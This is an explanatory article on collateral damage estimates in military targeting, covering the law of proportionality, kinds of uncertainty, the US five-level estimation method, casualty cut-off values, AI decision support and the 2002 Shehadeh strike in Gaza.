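# Collateral damage estimates, uncertainty and AI decision support in military targeting

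## Proportionality, casualty estimates and kinds of uncertainty

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm a planned military strike will do to civilians and to civilian objects such as homes and schools. Commanders need one because the proportionality rule in the law of war forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Military staff now prepare the estimate partly with software, and often express it as the number of civilians they expect the strike to harm.

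### Proportionality, distinction and precautions

The treaty text of the proportionality rule is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker who expects to harm civilians while striking a lawful target may therefore proceed only if that harm is not excessive compared with the expected military gain.

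Expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage are both forecasts, so the proportionality test applies to what the attacker could expect beforehand. The death toll alone proves neither a violation nor compliance. The article sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths, no ratio of deaths to military advantage, and no probability threshold. Lawyers disagree about what it requires of a commander whose estimate is uncertain, a question that arose over an Israeli strike in Gaza in 2002.

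By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The US military's targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), nonetheless uses nearly the same wording.

People often confuse proportionality with two other duties. Distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. When there is doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Proportionality applies only once a target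 has passed this test, so bombing a school that no armed force uses is unlawful even if nobody is hurt.

The duty to take feasible precautions, in Article 57, governs how attacks are planned and carried out. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A strike can satisfy proportionality and still breach this duty, for instance if an available smaller bomb would have achieved the same result with fewer deaths. Quéguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, regards these precautions as clear standards of conduct, even though their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements.

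Article 57 also applies the proportionality test at two stages. Planners must not decide to launch a disproportionate attack, and anyone carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not a military one. An estimate that was sound during planning may therefore no longer be sufficient when the attack is carried out.

### One planned strike, from target to review

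Van Hoofstat (2018), in slides on targeting for a society of military lawyers, gives a sample target card for an enemy headquarters. The card lists the weapon as a Mk-82 (a 500-pound bomb) and the aim as degrading the enemy's ability to command its forces. The casualty estimate is 250 by day and 12 by night, and the instruction below it reads "Night time attack only".

US doctrine divides the process for such a strike into six phases, though staff may work on several at once. In phase 1 the commander sets objectives and gives guidance on which kinds of target matter most. In phase 2 analysts study the enemy's systems, identify the headquarters as part of one, and compile a file on it with intelligence, coordinates and legal information. A commander who sees a high risk that analysts have misjudged a target, or that civilians also use it, can ask intelligence agencies to vet it. Their answers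 clarify the uncertainty but do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Validation is a further check on whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when it may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

The casualty estimate is part of phase 3. Specialists first work out which parts of the headquarters are vulnerable, then match weapons to them. In this matching, called weaponeering, they use the size, shape and hardness of the target and the height and angle at which the weapon arrives to calculate how many weapons of a given type would produce the damage the commander wants. Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm to civilians from each type of weapon being considered. The US method has five levels of increasing detail, and only the most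 detailed produces a casualty count. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that all estimates from this phase apply only to a specific weapon and target under particular conditions, and that fairly minor changes may invalidate them.

In phase 4 the commander receives the intelligence on the target, the weapon calculations, the collateral damage estimate and a calculation of how likely the weapon is to reach the target. The commander uses the collateral damage estimate to judge proportionality and can consult a military lawyer. Under the doctrine, the decision may not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process", nor on casualty figures alone. The figures do help determine who decides, because a target whose expected harm exceeds set criteria goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Some operations have also set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian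 casualties above which a strike needs approval from higher command.

In phase 5, aircrews and their units plan the mission in detail and carry out the strike. Before they attack, someone must confirm that the target is still at the location in the file and still matches its description. This step is called positive identification, which Viveros Álvarez, a legal expert who served on the UN's advisory body on AI, describes as "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate". If the intelligence is faulty and the building is no longer a lawful objective, the force must call off the attack. In phase 6, analysts assess what the strike achieved and whether to strike again, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

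Many strikes get less time than this. When a target appears unexpectedly, US forces go through a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), normally within the current 24-hour planning period. They choose the weapon and assess the risk while operators try to keep the target in view.

### Four things that can be uncertain

Take the headquarters again. A commander deciding whether to bomb it could be wrong about four quite different matters.

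One kind of uncertainty is about what the target is. A building identified as a headquarters may never have been one, or the staff may have moved out. Such errors concern distinction and the duty to verify. They also make the casualty estimate less reliable, because planners who believe a building holds soldiers will not count the people inside as civilians.

Another uncertainty is who is near the target. On the sample card, the estimate for the same bomb on the same building is about twenty times higher by day than by night. The night estimate depends on people being where the planners assume they are.

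The weapon's effects are also uncertain. The weapon may miss its aimpoint or fail to explode, and walls may stop fragments or collapse. The weapon may also detonate explosives or fuel stored at or near the target, causing a secondary explosion. A collateral damage estimate covers these effects and the number of people nearby, which together determine the civilian harm.

The last kind of uncertainty is about how much the strike will achieve, which is the other half of the proportionality test. Destroying a headquarters does not guarantee that the enemy loses control of its troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to consider how long the enemy would need to recover, what reserves it holds, how easily it could move the function elsewhere, and how long the damage would take to have a measurable effect. The collateral damage estimate includes none of this, so a commander can have an excellent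 forecast of civilian deaths but only a vague idea of the military advantage to weigh against them.

### Chance, missing knowledge and deep uncertainty

Each of these can be uncertain for different reasons. Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) describe the first as what we "can't know" and the second as what we "don't know" in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

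Before a fair coin is tossed, the result is a matter of chance, and no amount of study will reveal it. Once the coin has landed and a hand covers it, the probability of heads is still one half, but the uncertainty is now missing knowledge, because lifting the hand would reveal the result. As Kutej and Rass (2026) explain in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, better data can reduce missing knowledge but cannot remove chance variation. Planners therefore have to leave a margin for chance.

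Van der Bles and colleagues report that a US penny spun on its edge comes up heads only about 20 percent of the time, so a person who assumes a probability of one half has the wrong number. If a trickster supplied a coin with two heads, the whole model of a fair coin is wrong. How much to trust that model depends on the evidence about the situation, and van der Bles and colleagues doubt that anyone can readily quantify that trust.

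Deep uncertainty goes further. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. An 18-year-old choosing a trade for the next forty years faces deep uncertainty, because nobody can list the jobs that will exist by then or estimate their probabilities, and the family may disagree about what counts as a good result. Kutej and Rass use the narrower term "ignorance" for cases in which analysts cannot give even a plausible range. They treat it as a separate category because many methods assume that there is some knowledge to formalise.

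The scatter of bombs around an aimpoint is mostly chance, and test data can describe it. Uncertainty about how many people are asleep in a building right now comes from missing knowledge, because a true number exists and another night of observation might bring planners closer to it. Whether losing one headquarters will change the course of a campaign is often deeply uncertain. These kinds of uncertainty also mix. A forecast of who will be in the building tomorrow night involves both planners' incomplete knowledge of the residents and some chance in who comes home.

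### Point estimates and calibration

The figure of 12 on the sample card is a point estimate, with no range or probability attached. Kutej and Rass object to single probability estimates in risk assessment because such estimates show neither the possible range nor the assumptions behind them. The same objection applies to casualty figures. A reader of the card cannot tell whether the planners thought 10 to 14 deaths likely or considered 60 plausible.

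Two very different strikes can have the same average number of expected civilian deaths, so a commander who receives only the average cannot tell them apart. One strike might be almost certain to kill 12 civilians, while another has a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 120. The average for the second is also 12 (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 120).

A casualty estimate may also have false precision, meaning that it looks more exact than its basis allows. For example, a reader may take "twelve" for a count when planners reached it by assuming a certain number of residents per floor. In that case, it might be more accurate to write "around ten, perhaps several times that".

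Calibration is agreement between forecasts and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10 of every 100 days given a 10 percent chance of rain. If well-calibrated planners put the chance of killing at least one civilian at 10 percent in each of 100 strikes, about 10 of those strikes would be expected to do so. If 30 do, the forecasts were probably too low. A single strike is weak evidence of calibration, so checking it requires a record of many forecasts, stated as probabilities or ranges, and a reliable count of the resulting deaths.

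### AI decision support systems

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and offer findings or recommendations to people who make military decisions. *Algorithms of war* (2023), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, includes predictions among the possible outputs. Such a system differs from an autonomous weapon, which can engage a target on its own. Computer assistance is older than the present wave of AI. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed "targeting automation" as decision support and urged commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, while maintaining due diligence in the analysis.

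AI decision support systems can now influence most steps of a strike. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, a law article on the war in Gaza, describes some systems that propose targets, others that calculate expected collateral damage, and others that suggest a course of action. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) treats it as common for militaries to consider such outputs when they identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage, tasks that belong to phases 2 and 3.

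*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, follows AI through six stages, from sensor data to the assessment after the strike. In its fictional example, algorithms scan satellite images of a town for changes and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Airwars states that advanced militaries use this technology today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

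In all these uses, a person formally makes the decision. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help reduce civilian harm, but insists that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) questions the common assumption that such tools are benign because they only assist human decision-makers.

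Part of that worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Viveros Álvarez uses the term a little more broadly, for military personnel under time pressure who prefer action to inaction and do not thoroughly verify the system's output. Under either definition, an operator would show automation bias if they saw children walk into a building on live video but approved the strike anyway because the software listed the building as a barracks.

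## The United States collateral damage estimation method

The US military estimates civilian harm with a written procedure called the collateral damage methodology (CDM). The procedure is part of instruction CJCSI 3160.01, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. Two versions are public, one from 2009 and version B from 2015. Van Hoofstat's sample target card closely matches the format US analysts use to report a result under these rules.

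The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a slide briefing, lists in order five questions that analysts have to answer before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental dangers within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, avoid collateral damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack injure or kill? Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so that a higher commander may need to decide?

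To answer these questions, analysts work through up to five levels, each of which gives a result of "low" or "high". A low result normally ends the analysis, while a high result moves it to a more detailed level. Because only level 5 counts people, the commander receives no casualty figure for a strike that gets a low result earlier.

### The hazard area around an aim point

At every level, analysts draw an area around the target, called the collateral hazard area, and look for civilians and civilian objects inside it. To draw it, they look up a distance called the collateral effects radius in a reference table and measure it outward from the aim point or from the outline of the target.

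The radius covers both how far the weapon's effects reach and how far off the weapon might land. The second distance combines two errors. Delivery error is the radius of a circle around the aim point in which 90 percent of munitions should land. Target location error is the equivalent radius for uncertainty about the target's position. Weapons specialists square each error, add the squares and take the square root. For example, a hypothetical delivery error of 6 metres and location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres (√(36 + 64)). The specialists then add the reach of the warhead's effects and round the result up.

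The edge of the area marks a level of risk that the US military has decided to accept. At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the limit at a less than 10 percent probability that a person standing unprotected on open rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform would be seriously wounded. A low result therefore does not mean that nobody will be hurt. Because the radius includes an allowance for error, the risk to someone just outside it should usually be well under 10 percent. But the analysts do not count the people there, and a small risk to each person in a large crowd can add up to several expected casualties.

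### Levels 1 to 4: choosing a weapon that misses civilians

Level 1 starts with the analyst confirming that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement permit an attack. If either condition is not met, the process stops. The analyst does not make the identification, but every later step depends on it being correct. This dependence is serious because most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets, according to recent operational feedback that the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited in 2009. They repeated the remark in 2015.

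The analyst then marks the target's outline and checks whether the target is "dual-use", meaning it serves both civilians and the military. Every dual-use target needs a level 5 casualty estimate. For other targets, the analyst draws a hazard area using a single radius that covers almost every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and searches that area for civilian objects. Any structure counts, whatever its size, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building with no roof. The analyst also checks for human shields and for facilities that could release toxic clouds, floodwater or fire.

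This search relies on satellite or aerial imagery and on the no-strike list. The Joint Staff briefing divides the list into two categories. The first includes embassies, religious sites, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and dams. The second includes housing, markets, public utilities and any facility whose function is unknown. The list is less useful when its locations are wrong, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates taken from some coarser imagery are not accurate enough for automated estimation tools.

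Imagery also goes out of date. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff required pictures no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 version of the rule, an analyst who has nothing newer than 90 days must tell the commander about the added risk. Even a picture that meets the limit would not show that a family moved into a building last month.

If the hazard area is empty and none of the other checks raises a concern, the result is "CDE 1 low", and the force may use nearly any conventional weapon. Otherwise the analyst continues to level 2.

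At level 2 the analyst checks whether using a guided weapon would keep civilian objects outside the hazard area. The reference table has one radius for guided weapons with a single warhead and another for guided cluster weapons, which scatter many small bombs. Each radius is the largest for any warhead of that type, so the analyst does not yet need to pick a particular weapon. If no civilian object falls inside the new radius, the force may use any guided weapon of that type. If one does, the strike goes to level 3.

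Unguided weapons cannot pass at level 2. The 2009 version included a rough check on whether the target was large enough for an unguided bomb or artillery shell to hit it reliably. The Joint Chiefs of Staff removed this check in 2015, and analysts now take unguided weapons straight to level 3.

At level 3 the analyst compares two distances for a specific warhead and fuze. In an invented example, the nearest house is 120 metres from the aim point and the radius for a bomb exploding on the surface is 150 metres. The house is inside that radius, so the result is high. If the same bomb has a delayed fuze and explodes underground, the earth absorbs most of its fragments, and the main danger becomes debris thrown out of the crater. If that reduces the radius to 90 metres, the result is low, but the force must use that fuze with either the same warhead or one with a smaller radius.

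After a high result, a strike goes to level 4 if the civilians at risk are in buildings and a delayed fuze is possible. If the area contains an outdoor place, such as a sports ground, the strike needs a casualty estimate at level 5.

At Level 4, the analyst turns to whether the blast would damage nearby buildings. Fragments matter less because the bomb must normally explode underground or inside the target building. The radius now depends on how the nearby buildings are constructed, and an analyst who cannot tell may use an average for an "unknown" structure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the limit both as less than 1 percent structural damage and as a less than 1 percent probability of such damage. Which of these two different quantities the tables use is unclear from the public text.

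The analyst also assumes at this level that civilians are indoors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defend this by arguing that nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. They also acknowledge that specialists have not characterised the effects of blast debris, although operations have shown that it is a significant hazard.

If the nearest building is outside the level 4 radius, the strike passes, but its warhead and delayed fuze cannot be changed. Otherwise, it goes to level 5. For a target with several aim points, the most restrictive result applies to the whole target.

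Each level reduces the danger to civilians by taking options away from the attacker. A smaller or buried bomb may fail to destroy the target, and a prescribed direction of approach may expose the aircraft to enemy fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff present the method as a way to balance the risks to civilians, the mission and the force's own troops. A commander who thinks the restrictions make the strike too likely to fail can ask for a different weapon and a new estimate.

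When time is short, aircrew or soldiers near the target may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that can increase risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain, and they usually do not permit level 4 analysis in the field.

### Level 5: estimating casualties

A strike reaches level 5 when no available choice of weapon keeps civilians out of the hazard area, or when the target has a feature that always requires a casualty estimate, such as dual use. The analyst lists every affected building and outdoor place, and for each one calculates:

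Casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's floor space inside the hazard area, in square feet. The analyst multiplies the building's length by its width and number of floors, then by the fraction of the building inside the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table covering about two dozen kinds of place, including village houses, apartment blocks, schools, restaurants and stadiums. Each has separate figures for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays. The released instruction contains only an empty template of the table, because each regional command is responsible for its own figures. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to agree with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre,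 on their priorities for new tables.

These figures describe a type of building in a region, not the specific building next to the target. A command with better information, such as a record of when people come and go, may use that instead. The daytime hours are also approximate. If a command cannot responsibly assess local habits, "day" runs from morning twilight to evening twilight, so the estimate for a house struck at dawn could use the daytime figure while the whole family is still in bed.

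The population data may also be old. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told the trade publication Defense Daily that planners used historical census figures, which gave their models "a built-in bias".

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the analyst expects to become casualties. It can be only 1.0 or 0.25. Outdoor places and dual-use targets get 1.0. For other buildings, the analyst divides the hazard radius in half. A building with any part in the inner half gets 1.0, and one that only the outer half touches gets 0.25, because its walls offer some protection. The Joint Staff briefing illustrates this with an attack on a bridge near a football stadium, a restaurant and a garage. The stadium and one of the buildings get 1.0, and the other building gets 0.25.

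The glossary defines a casualty as a person who is dead, missing, ill or injured, so an estimate of 12 casualties is not a forecast of 12 deaths. Anyone who compares an estimate with a death toll has to allow for this.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a building has 10 people per 1,000 square metres, 800 square metres of it lie inside the hazard area, and the casualty factor is 0.5. The estimate is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 casualties. The real method uses square feet and does not permit a casualty factor of 0.5, but that value keeps the arithmetic simple.

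Suppose the planners are unsure of the density, and the true figure could be anywhere from half to three times the one in the table. Half the density would give 2 casualties, and three times the density would give 12. Because the formula only multiplies, a percentage error in any input produces the same percentage error in the result. The range of 2 to 12 assumes that the affected area and the casualty factor are exactly right.

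Errors in the density table are particularly important because they affect many strikes, whereas an error in measuring one building affects only the strikes near it. If the table gives too few people for apartment blocks in a city, every estimate that uses that figure will be too low, and the errors will not cancel out over a campaign.

The second example follows the actual rules. A bomb's hazard area includes part of an apartment block and part of an open-air market.

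| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Factor | Casualties, day | Casualties, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block, outer half of the radius | 1,800 | 4 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Market | 2,000 | 15 | 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 32 | 5 |

The commander would see estimates of 32 casualties by day and 5 by night. If the cut-off value were 10, the strike would get a low result with the restriction "Night attack only".

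The result is sensitive to where the apartment block stands. If one corner were in the inner half of the radius, the block's factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0. With the affected area unchanged, the night estimate would rise from 5 to 18 and the day estimate to 38. Both would exceed the cut-off, so the strike would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated that authority. A measurement error of a few metres could therefore change the result the commander received.

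The estimate also depends on how the analyst treats nearby buildings that differ in strength. The analyst may base the radius on the weakest one or assess each separately. Using the weakest can give a higher casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow both approaches but require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed.

One of the counting rules also changed between the 2009 and 2015 versions. Under the 2009 rule, everyone expected inside a dual-use building counted as a casualty, however little of the building the hazard area covered, unless intelligence analysts had produced their own population estimate. The 2015 rule counts only the people expected in the part of the building within the hazard radius. For a large ministry or power station, this can give a much lower estimate for the same bomb.

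### What the instruction leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that their method is not an exact science and that "no precise means exists to predict noncombatant demographics". They also write that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count".

Both versions exclude people who happen to be passing through. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the examples of cars on a road and people walking down the street, whose presence planners cannot predict with reasonable certainty. But if intelligence points to a predictable crowd, such as rush-hour traffic, a football match or a parade, analysts must account for it.

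The 2015 list of exclusions includes secondary explosions, which the 2009 list did not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that damage from sources such as a weapons cache or fuel tanks for military equipment "cannot be consistently measured or predicted". They advise commanders to bear the additional risk in mind, but give no number or method for doing so. For chemical plants and other known sources of toxic clouds, by contrast, a specialist agency models the release, and analysts add the agency's casualty figure to their own if the weapon's effects on the plant are unavoidable. There is no such model for a hidden arms store, and planners may not know that the store exists or how much it holds.

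The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors or an operator's decision to change tactics. Ground conditions can differ from those assumed in the tables, and on flat open terrain the true hazard radius may be significantly larger than the published one. Analysts do not have to produce an estimate for many direct-fire weapons, including tank guns and aircraft cannon, because the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from the explosive in each one.

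The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the method produces "a conservative characterization of the risk". Some of its steps are conservative. Analysts round up, use the least accurate guidance system when they set the radius for guided bombs, and treat everyone in the affected part of a dual-use target as a civilian unless they have better information. But the method leaves out passers-by and secondary explosions, which can only add to the harm, so the total estimate is not necessarily conservative. It may well be too high for a strike on an isolated building in the desert, but could be far too low for a strike on an arms depot in a town.

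Little of this uncertainty appears in the final result given to the commander. The summary line on the instruction's quick guide has spaces for the level, low or high, the type of weapon, any restrictions, and separate casualty figures for day, night and episodic events. It has no space for a range. A separate rule requires staff to tell the commander, orally or on the target graphic, about the "assumptions, errors, and uncertainties" in the techniques used to reduce harm. How well a commander understands the uncertainty therefore depends largely on the briefing.

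### The cut-off value

Under the 2009 and 2015 versions, staff used the level 5 estimate mainly for comparison with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the commander's "primary decision aid". If the estimate for at least one time of day was at or below the cut-off, the strike was "CDE 5 low" and could go ahead at that time, subject to the commander's judgement. If every estimate was above the cut-off, the strike was "CDE 5 high" and went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision.

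The Secretary of Defense or the President could set the cut-off for each operation, and regional commanders could set their own if Washington gave no guidance. The instruction itself did not specify a number. Staying below the cut-off did not make an attack lawful, because the commander still had to judge proportionality.

In an interview with Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traced the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar that day. A lawyer at US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, refused to allow a strike because nobody could prove who the four people around Omar were. Gersten was certain they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never killed him.

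Some months later, according to Gersten, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. With a cut-off of 6, a commander could treat the four unidentified people as civilians and still attack without establishing who they were. The planners for the 2003 invasion of Iraq used a limit of 30. Defense Daily reports that the limits had come to be called NCV by 2011, although the 2009 instruction already uses the term.

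Cut-off values became common in the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. For much of the Obama administration, the value for most targets was zero, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The value varied with the target's importance. Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said that a strike on Osama bin Laden would have had a cut-off of 30, while the cut-off for a low-level commander was typically zero.

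A cut-off of zero casualties was strict at level 5, because analysts round up and an estimate of 0.2 becomes 1. But a strike that had passed at levels 1 to 4 had no casualty estimate to compare with the cut-off. The written method therefore allowed some risk to civilians, including people it leaves out, even when the cut-off was zero.

In 2018 the Pentagon stopped using cut-off values and removed them from its doctrine. Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, told Defense Daily that the department "did not find them to be either effective or useful".

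Supporters of a fixed number argue that it makes commanders think about civilians before they attack. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what level of harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, argued that people who direct air strikes need such a check because they are often too remote from the population. He also said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. This is plausible but hard to establish from the Iraq campaign alone, because the rules were loosest when the fighting had moved into the crowded districts of west Mosul, where any air campaign would probably have killed more people.

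Opponents doubt that a number can replace a commander's judgement. Gersten objected that a number leaves out the confusion and time pressure of combat. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, argued that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and backfires by prolonging the war, which gives groups such as the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Deptula's argument applies more to very low cut-offs than to cut-offs in general, since a government could set the number at 10 or 20 and adjust it for each target.

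Gersten's experience could support either side. When a strike needed a higher cut-off, such as 14 or 15, Gersten telephoned Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night. Austin approved these requests "100 times out of 100". An opponent could say that the cut-off delayed strikes without stopping any. A supporter could answer that a senior general had to hear about each of these strikes, and that Gersten may have dropped weaker proposals before calling. Gersten's account doesn't show whether the cut-off prevented any strikes, because it includes only the requests that Gersten made.

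The most basic objection is that the estimate may be unreliable. Garlasco argued that the cut-off served little purpose if commanders could not trust the number they compared with it, and said that the Pentagon had not checked its forecasts against actual deaths. In the first worked example, an estimate of 4 passes a cut-off of 5, even though the true figure could be as high as 12. A commander who saw that range might still approve the strike, but would know that passing the cut-off did not rule out a much worse result. Abolishing the cut-off does not solve this problem, because the commander still has to use the same estimate to judge proportionality.

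### Version C

When Defense Daily reported on the subject, during Austin's later term as Secretary of Defense, US commands were using version C, a classified successor to the 2015 text. The Pentagon confirmed that this version eliminated cut-off values and called the change one of many lessons from the campaign in Iraq and Syria. Outsiders therefore cannot check what now separates a low result from a high one at level 5, or whether analysts still leave out secondary explosions and passers-by.

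Software now performs part of the estimate. The 2009 version of the method already authorised two computer tools, though analysts could also apply it by hand. The Pentagon later adopted the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which incorporated an earlier estimation program and automated more of the process. Automation can prevent arithmetic mistakes and speed up measurement, but a program that uses the same density table will reproduce the table's errors.

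The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. New weapon radius tables were due at least twice a year under the released 2009 version and annually under the released 2015 version. Howard said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many other factors affect the outcome. Larry Lewis, who worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and said such statistics were practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm differ.

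## The 2002 Shehadeh strike and the law on uncertain estimates

On the night of 22 July 2002, an Israeli F-16 dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in a crowded part of Gaza City. It killed Salah Shehadeh, the leader of Hamas's military wing, whom Israel blamed for many deadly attacks. The planners had correctly identified the man and the house, and the bomb landed where they aimed it. It also killed 13 civilians, most of them in the structures next door.

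### What the planners expected

The Israel Security Agency (ISA, or Shin Bet), the domestic security service, had followed Shehadeh between seven hideouts. Planners twice abandoned an attack because they had information that his daughter was present, according to *Rethinking Targeted Killing Policy* (Krebs, 2016), a law article that draws on the published Hebrew report of a later Israeli commission. A few days before the strike, the agency found Shehadeh in a flat above a warehouse, with a garage and some tin shacks nearby.

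Planners considered using two half-ton bombs, but thought them less likely to kill Shehadeh and feared that one would miss and hit civilians. Meyerstein adds in *Case Study* (2002) that two weeks earlier, a quarter-ton bomb had only partly destroyed a workshop in Khan Yunis, and the militant inside had escaped.

On 19 July, Air Force representatives told a planning meeting that the surroundings would suffer severe damage even if the bomb landed exactly as planned. They expected at least several dead and wounded in the shacks. The planners believed the garage was empty at night.

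Senior officials disagreed about whether to go ahead. The ISA's deputy head decided to look for a plan that would better protect civilians, but a regional head appealed and the agency's director reversed the decision. The army's head of operations then recommended waiting until the people in the shacks had left. At the final meeting, the deputy chief of staff also objected. The chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, approved the strike, assuming that the garage would be empty and that the deaths of a few bystanders would be proportionate to the attacks Shehadeh was planning. The defence minister, who was abroad, approved it after a telephone briefing that left out the alternatives, the danger to people in the shacks and the disagreement among officials.

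Krebs names the dead and says where most of them were, so it is possible to set the forecast beside the result.

| Place | What planners expected | Who died |
|---|---|---|
| The house | Shehadeh and his wife present, daughter absent | Shehadeh, an assistant, his wife and his daughter |
| Tin shacks | At least several dead and wounded | 7, including a mother and her five children |
| Garage | Nobody there at night | 3, a mother and her two children |
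| Street | No forecast on record | 1 passer-by |

The mistaken belief about the garage accounts for three of the 11 deaths outside the house. Seven people died in the shacks, where the Air Force had predicted deaths. It is hard to say how wrong that prediction was, because its estimate of "at least several" has no upper limit and does not separate the dead from the wounded.

Reports from 2002 differ from Krebs's version. In Meyerstein's account, based largely on the Israeli press, the Air Force expected neighbours to suffer nothing worse than shock and minor wounds, while Shin Bet thought the nearby buildings were inhabited. Krebs's version is probably more reliable on what officials said at the 19 July meeting because the commission heard testimony and reviewed documents, although the agencies under investigation supplied that evidence. Meyerstein puts the number of civilians killed at 15,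 while the Israeli army gave 13, according to Dawn's *Israelis admit mistakes in Gaza strike*.

### What the commission found

The army's own inquiry reported lapses in the information about civilians near Shehadeh within two weeks. The military's chief lawyer decided against a criminal investigation, and human rights groups petitioned the Supreme Court to reverse that decision. During the case, the state agreed to an outside inquiry. In 2008, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert appointed a Special Investigatory Commission of three men with military or security careers. Tova Strasberg-Cohen, a retired Supreme Court judge, took over after the chairman died, and the commission reported in February 2011.

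The Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary, *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission*, reports that the commission found Shehadeh to be a lawful target. It found the harm to civilians disproportionate in hindsight, but concluded that the decision-makers had not foreseen it and had not been indifferent to human life. The commission blamed incomplete and inconsistent intelligence about the garage and shacks, and "a lack of sufficient understanding regarding the uncertainty" that this intelligence created.

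According to Krebs, officials at one point in the process had no information about whether people were near the house, and somebody reported this lack of information as information that nobody was there.

The ISA had studied Shehadeh for far longer than the few days it spent on the neighbours, and it feared that further surveillance would reveal the operation. The commission said that these reasons "may explain the failure, but not justify it". It recommended that the agency collect more intelligence on civilians and point out gaps in it. It also wanted politicians to hear about serious disagreements between senior officials.

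Better reporting of this sort would have helped the defence minister, who did not know that anyone had objected. It would probably have made less difference to Yaalon, who heard the objections in person and approved the strike anyway.

### The reasonable commander test

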